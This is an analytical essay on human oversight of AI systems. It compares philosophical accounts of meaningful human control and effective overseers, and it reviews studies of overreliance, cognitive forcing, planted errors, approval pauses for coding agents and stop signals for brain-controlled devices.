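Their first condition is *tracking*, which means that the system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. They illustrate a failure with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed to make no mistakes, but most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it had learned to look for snow and would call a husky in snow a wolf.

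A good track record can't prove that a system responds to what its users care about. To test that, someone has to change a relevant fact and see whether the output changes. For example, a hospital could add a drug allergy to a test patient's file and check whether the AI's treatment plan changes.

The other condition is *tracing*. The system's behaviour has to lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for how it is used. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon isn't under meaningful human control.

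The person doesn't have to be present when the harm happens. We hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink, even if the driver could no longer steer properly. Some critics of autonomous weapons want a human to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an earlier decision can be enough in principle, but they doubt that today's commanders understand such weapons well enough to make that decision.

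### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start with the overseer instead of the system. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would make a real difference | The stop button is broken |
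| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what to do | A warning leaves only a few seconds to understand the problem |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes paying attention | Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | A racist who oversees university admissions overrides high rankings for people of colour |

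The first three conditions are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so on their account an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer is morally responsible for reducing the risk and has fitting intentions. This helps identify a moral crumple zone. A company that gave its overseer no working way to intervene can't fairly blame that person for failing to prevent the harm.

All four conditions come in degrees. A factory robot may need a stop button within reach, while the overseer of a system that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem.

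### Where the two tests disagree

A commander might knowingly use a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, to gain a military advantage from an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this weapon is under meaningful human control, since it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly culpable. But the commander fails Sterz and colleagues' test, which requires fitting intentions. Meaningful control in the first sense lets us identify who is to blame, but doesn't make the outcome safer.

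A system that nobody is watching can also pass some tests of meaningful control and fail another. Adaptive brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease adjusts itself in a fraction of a second. It could pass the tests of tracking and tracing if it responds to the right brain signal and the clinician who set its limits understands it and accepts responsibility. But no overseer has the causal power to stop an individual adjustment.

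Suppose a zoologist checks every answer from the wolf detector and corrects the ones that depend on snow. The zoologist meets all four conditions, but the software still fails to track the right feature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the zoologist is part of the system, and that the two together do track it. Their verdict depends on where we draw the system's boundary, which is hard to decide when person and machine are tightly coupled.

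It makes sense to use both tests, because the four conditions are better for finding out whether a particular person can prevent harm now, while tracking and tracing are better for judging earlier decisions, such as how to design the system and where to use it.

### What fails first in the three running cases

The user of a brain-controlled arm loses causal power first. For example, an arm used at home might take over near its target, as UCLA's did, while reaching for a cup. The user is paying attention, sees steam at the last moment, understands the danger and wants to stop, but the arm no longer responds to their commands. Tracking fails at the same moment, because the arm keeps moving despite the user's new reason to stop.

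Tracing is also at risk outside the laboratory, because knowledge is divided between the user and the engineers as it was between the commanders and the programmers. The user knows that people will hold them accountable for scalding someone, but may not know how the decoder treats an unusual signal. The engineers know more about the decoder, but may assume that the user answers for what it does.

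The physician with a language model has plenty of causal power, since nothing reaches the patient until she signs. Epistemic access fails first, because if the AI never asked about a recent trip abroad, she can't see that the answer is missing. Tracking fails for the same reason. The AI's draft would be the same even if the patient had just returned from a region with malaria and needed different tests.

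The developer with a coding agent can refuse any request, and at the start of the day probably knows enough to judge most of them. Self-control, broadly understood to include attention, tends to fail first. After fifty harmless requests, the developer is in much the same position as the person watching the fleet of vehicles.

The developer is both user and overseer. These roles share some goals, since a developer who wants the bug fixed also wants the customer database to survive. But they can also conflict, as they do for the hiring manager Sterz and colleagues describe, who has to invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the AI's ranking. One could argue that this conflict makes the developer's intentions fail even earlier. It does the most damage once the developer is tired and reading the next request feels like a waste of time.

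The right remedy depends on these differences. A larger "reject" button won't help a physician who doesn't know that anything is wrong. If the user of an arm can't stop it, a better explanation won't help either.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An obvious measure is to have physicians form their own view before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's opinion from the start. In the other, 43 wrote down their own answers first, then read the AI's opinion and a comparison of the two, and could revise their answers.

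| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing any AI opinion | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after seeing the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Scores did not differ significantly between physicians who answered first and those who saw the AI first (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of AI first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. On this evidence, physicians who want the highest average score have no reason to answer first.

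But the trial wasn't designed to test oversight. The AI was usually right, so people who leaned on it more would tend to score better. The researchers planted no errors, so we don't know which order would help physicians catch errors.

Answering first also had the benefit of leaving a record of what each physician thought without the AI. Everett and colleagues used this record to show that scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician consulted the AI and fell in 12. A hospital whose physicians always saw the AI's opinion first would have no way to identify the cases where scores fell.

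The trial also unexpectedly found that physicians' answers could influence the AI's analysis. Physicians in the answer-first group pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI hadn't seen a physician's answers. The physicians may have mistaken what was partly their own opinion for a second opinion. Software could prevent this by withholding the physician's answers until the AI has finished its analysis.

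### Making people think

Deciding first is a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes people think before they go on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have a similar purpose.

The best-known experiment with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues. Its analysis covered 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times out of four. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to either decide first, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The results below are for picking the right ingredient to remove.

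| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Advice with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but on the questions the AI got wrong they still did much worse than people with no AI. It also didn't improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. Participants had apparently become more sceptical of both good and bad advice. The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment whether deciding first is better than simply waiting. Most of the benefit also went to people who enjoy effortful thinking, and they may need the help least.

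*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later study with less encouraging results, in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the developer's case. In it, 214 people were given five writing tasks, each with an AI's step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Depending on their group, participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, questions about what would happen if a key step changed, both, or neither.

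The researchers conclude that the questions about assumptions worked best. Participants who got them accepted fewer faulty plans than those who got the "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from participants who got no questions. In a further analysis that allowed for differences between participants and tasks, the questions about assumptions lowered the odds of a correct judgment by more than half (odds ratio 0.45). If 60% of people judged a plan correctly without the questions, only about 40% would with them. This experiment therefore gives developers little reason to add such questions to their agents.

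### Showing people where to look

Forcing people to think may do little if they don't know what to consider. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An AI summary of a patient's record could make checking easier by linking each statement to the note it came from. The physician could then verify "no known allergies" with one click, although the links wouldn't reveal what the summary left out.

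Accuracy ratings beside the AI's advice can also direct physicians' attention. In a June 2026 trial of behavioural nudges (small changes in how a screen presents information) with 72 physicians, such ratings produced the 7.6-point gain mentioned earlier. This is the most encouraging result for a remedy so far. It is about half the size of the 14-point loss that wrong advice caused in the Pakistani trial, though the two trials differ too much for an exact comparison. Ratings help only when they are right, because a high rating on one of the AI's confident errors would discourage physicians from checking it.

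Sterz and colleagues describe a more radical approach, in which the AI offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. But they could not choose an answer outside it, so any gain in accuracy would come with less causal power.

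### A second reader without the assistant

Another person can supply the independent view that the physician lacks if they haven't seen the AI's output. A second reader who uses the same assistant may make the same mistake. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong prediction in 93 of 120 instances.

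A second reading of every case takes nearly as much work as having no assistant, but a hospital could use second readers only for a sample. With 10,000 cases a year and an AI that errs in 2% of them, a random 5% sample would contain about ten of the 200 errors. This would protect few patients directly, but it would let the hospital estimate how often its physicians and their assistant err together. To protect more patients, the hospital would have to send the most dangerous cases to second readers.

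### Keeping attention, skill and motives

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which warns that oversight degrades the overseer, also lists remedies. Most are proposals based on research in other fields and still need trials with AI agents. One is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the user catches them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

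Planted errors need careful handling, since a planted mistake in a prescription must never reach the patient. They are also a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the results in performance reviews, staff have a reason to learn what planted errors look like instead of looking for real ones.

A less intrusive sign is the time people spend on each review. If a developer's reviews get shorter while the agent's plans get longer and the approval rate stays the same, the developer has probably stopped reading closely. The developer may also have become faster with practice, so this pattern is better treated as a reason to run a proper test than as proof of carelessness.

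Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks should help with fatigue but may do less about complacency. Parasuraman's participants caught failures well when monitoring was their only task, so relieving overseers of other work while they review may help more.

Oversight also has to be bearable for the people doing it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses.

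Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI to preserve their skill. This supports epistemic access in the long run, because an overseer who can no longer read a scan can't tell when the AI has misread it. But if the assistant is good, patients may get worse care on the AI-free days. Physicians could instead practise on old cases with known outcomes, which would also show them when they were wrong, but this takes working time they could spend with patients.

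Employers can improve overseers' intentions by not rewarding them for the number of cases they approve, and by choosing overseers who don't benefit from approval. But accountability can backfire. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must write a report whenever they override a system may let a bad output stand to avoid justifying themselves. Employers could reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

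### Pausing before steps that can't be undone

A coding agent that edits a copy of a program can do little lasting harm, because the developer can throw the copy away. Deleting a database, paying an invoice or publishing private data may be hard to undo. Mitchell and colleagues propose letting agents work freely within set limits and requiring explicit verification before consequential actions. The agent could also finish a whole unit of work before presenting its changes, so that the developer can see how they fit together.

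Requiring approval only for irreversible actions protects causal power, because the developer decides while refusal can still prevent the harm. It also saves attention. If an agent now asks for permission 100 times a day and only five of those actions are irreversible, the developer could read five requests carefully instead of skimming 100.

The weakness of pausing before irreversible actions is that someone has to decide in advance which actions those are. Sending an email may look harmless, but the agent could send a customer's address to the wrong person. A series of small, reversible edits can also create a security hole that nobody notices until an attacker uses it. Pauses therefore work best when the agent's access is also limited, for example by blocking it from live customer data.

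### Stopping a brain-controlled device

A brain-computer interface needs a different kind of pause, because its user may have only one channel for giving commands. Suppose an arm asks for confirmation before it grips, and the decoder misreads one signal in ten, with independent errors. The confirmation step reduces the rate of unwanted grips from 10% to 1%, because the decoder must now misread two signals in a row. But it also lowers the success rate of wanted grips from 90% to 81%, because they now need two correct readings, and it doubles the user's effort.

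The errors may well be correlated, since a loose electrode or a tired user can spoil both signals. Confirmation through another channel, such as a blink or a switch pressed with the cheek, would be more reliable, but people who have lost all muscle control don't have this option.

The same problem is more urgent for a stop command, because one that goes through the decoder will fail when the decoder does. The error signals that some systems detect in the user's brain aren't reliable enough to replace a stop command. Designers could instead have the arm move only while it receives a steady "go" signal, much as a lawnmower runs only while its user holds the handle. This would tire the user, and noise would sometimes halt a movement the user wanted. Halting also isn't always safe, for instance when a wheelchair is halfway across a road.

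Users also need to know that the stop signal works before they depend on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check easy. The user of a brain-controlled wheelchair could test the stop signal every morning.

Logs support tracing when they separate the user's contribution from the device's. They should record the decoded command, the copilot's command, the weight given to each, the resulting movement and the software version. A log of only the user's commands can mislead, as in the earlier example of a user who steered down only to counteract the copilot. Even a complete log can't show what the user intended, and it helps only after the arm has moved.

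### When people only feel more in control

Some measures may improve the feeling of control more than control itself. *Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 study, put people in a simulated self-driving car and varied how much the car did for them and how it explained its choices. Automation lowered their ratings of control. Explanations partly restored those ratings, especially when the car gave both immediate and more distant reasons for what it did.

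The study measured felt control and intentional binding, neither of which shows whether participants could have made the car do something else. A passenger who hears why the car is changing lanes may feel more involved without having any more influence over the lane it takes. Explanations had less effect when the car did something other than what participants had said they wanted, so participants weren't entirely misled. But a helpful system usually does what its users want, and that is when it is hardest to test whether their feeling of control is accurate.

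Satisfaction is an equally poor guide. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, nearly all the physicians said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses, including physicians whose scores fell after they consulted it. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants rated the two sets of questions together as the most helpful, although the combination did no better than no questions. In *To Trust or to Think*, the people who trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong.

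To learn whether an explanation improves oversight, a company should count how many planted errors people catch with and without it. For a vehicle or a robotic arm, it could ask people at unexpected moments to stop the machine or change its course, and measure how often they succeed. An explanation that only raises people's ratings of how much control they have may make oversight worse, because people who feel in control have less reason to ask for a reliable way to stop or correct the system.

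### Is the friction worth it?

People use AI assistants largely to save time, and most of these measures reduce the time saved. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who followed the instructions to answer first spent about 92 seconds more on each case than those who saw the AI's opinion first, which adds up to about half an hour over 20 cases. Users may also dislike the safer design. A developer who finds the pauses annoying can switch to an agent without them and lose the protection they provide.

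The objection is strongest when the AI is more accurate than the person. If slowing people down mainly leads them to overturn correct answers, it takes more time and makes decisions less accurate. A hospital should then drop the extra step for that kind of case, or use it only on a sample to check that the AI is still as accurate as people believe.

The usual reply is to add friction only at high-stakes steps. A physician should form an independent view before starting a patient on chemotherapy, but she doesn't need one on the wording of an appointment letter. A developer can let an agent rename variables without interruption and require a pause before it works on the payment system. Rare pauses cause little disruption, and people are less likely to click through them out of habit.

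This reply is persuasive when the stakes are visible in advance, as they are with chemotherapy and payments. It works less well for errors that make a serious case look routine. If an AI-written note says "flu" when the patient has malaria, the case won't trigger a pause meant for high-stakes cases. To catch some of these errors, the hospital would also have to slow physicians down on a random sample of ordinary cases, most of which won't need the extra time.
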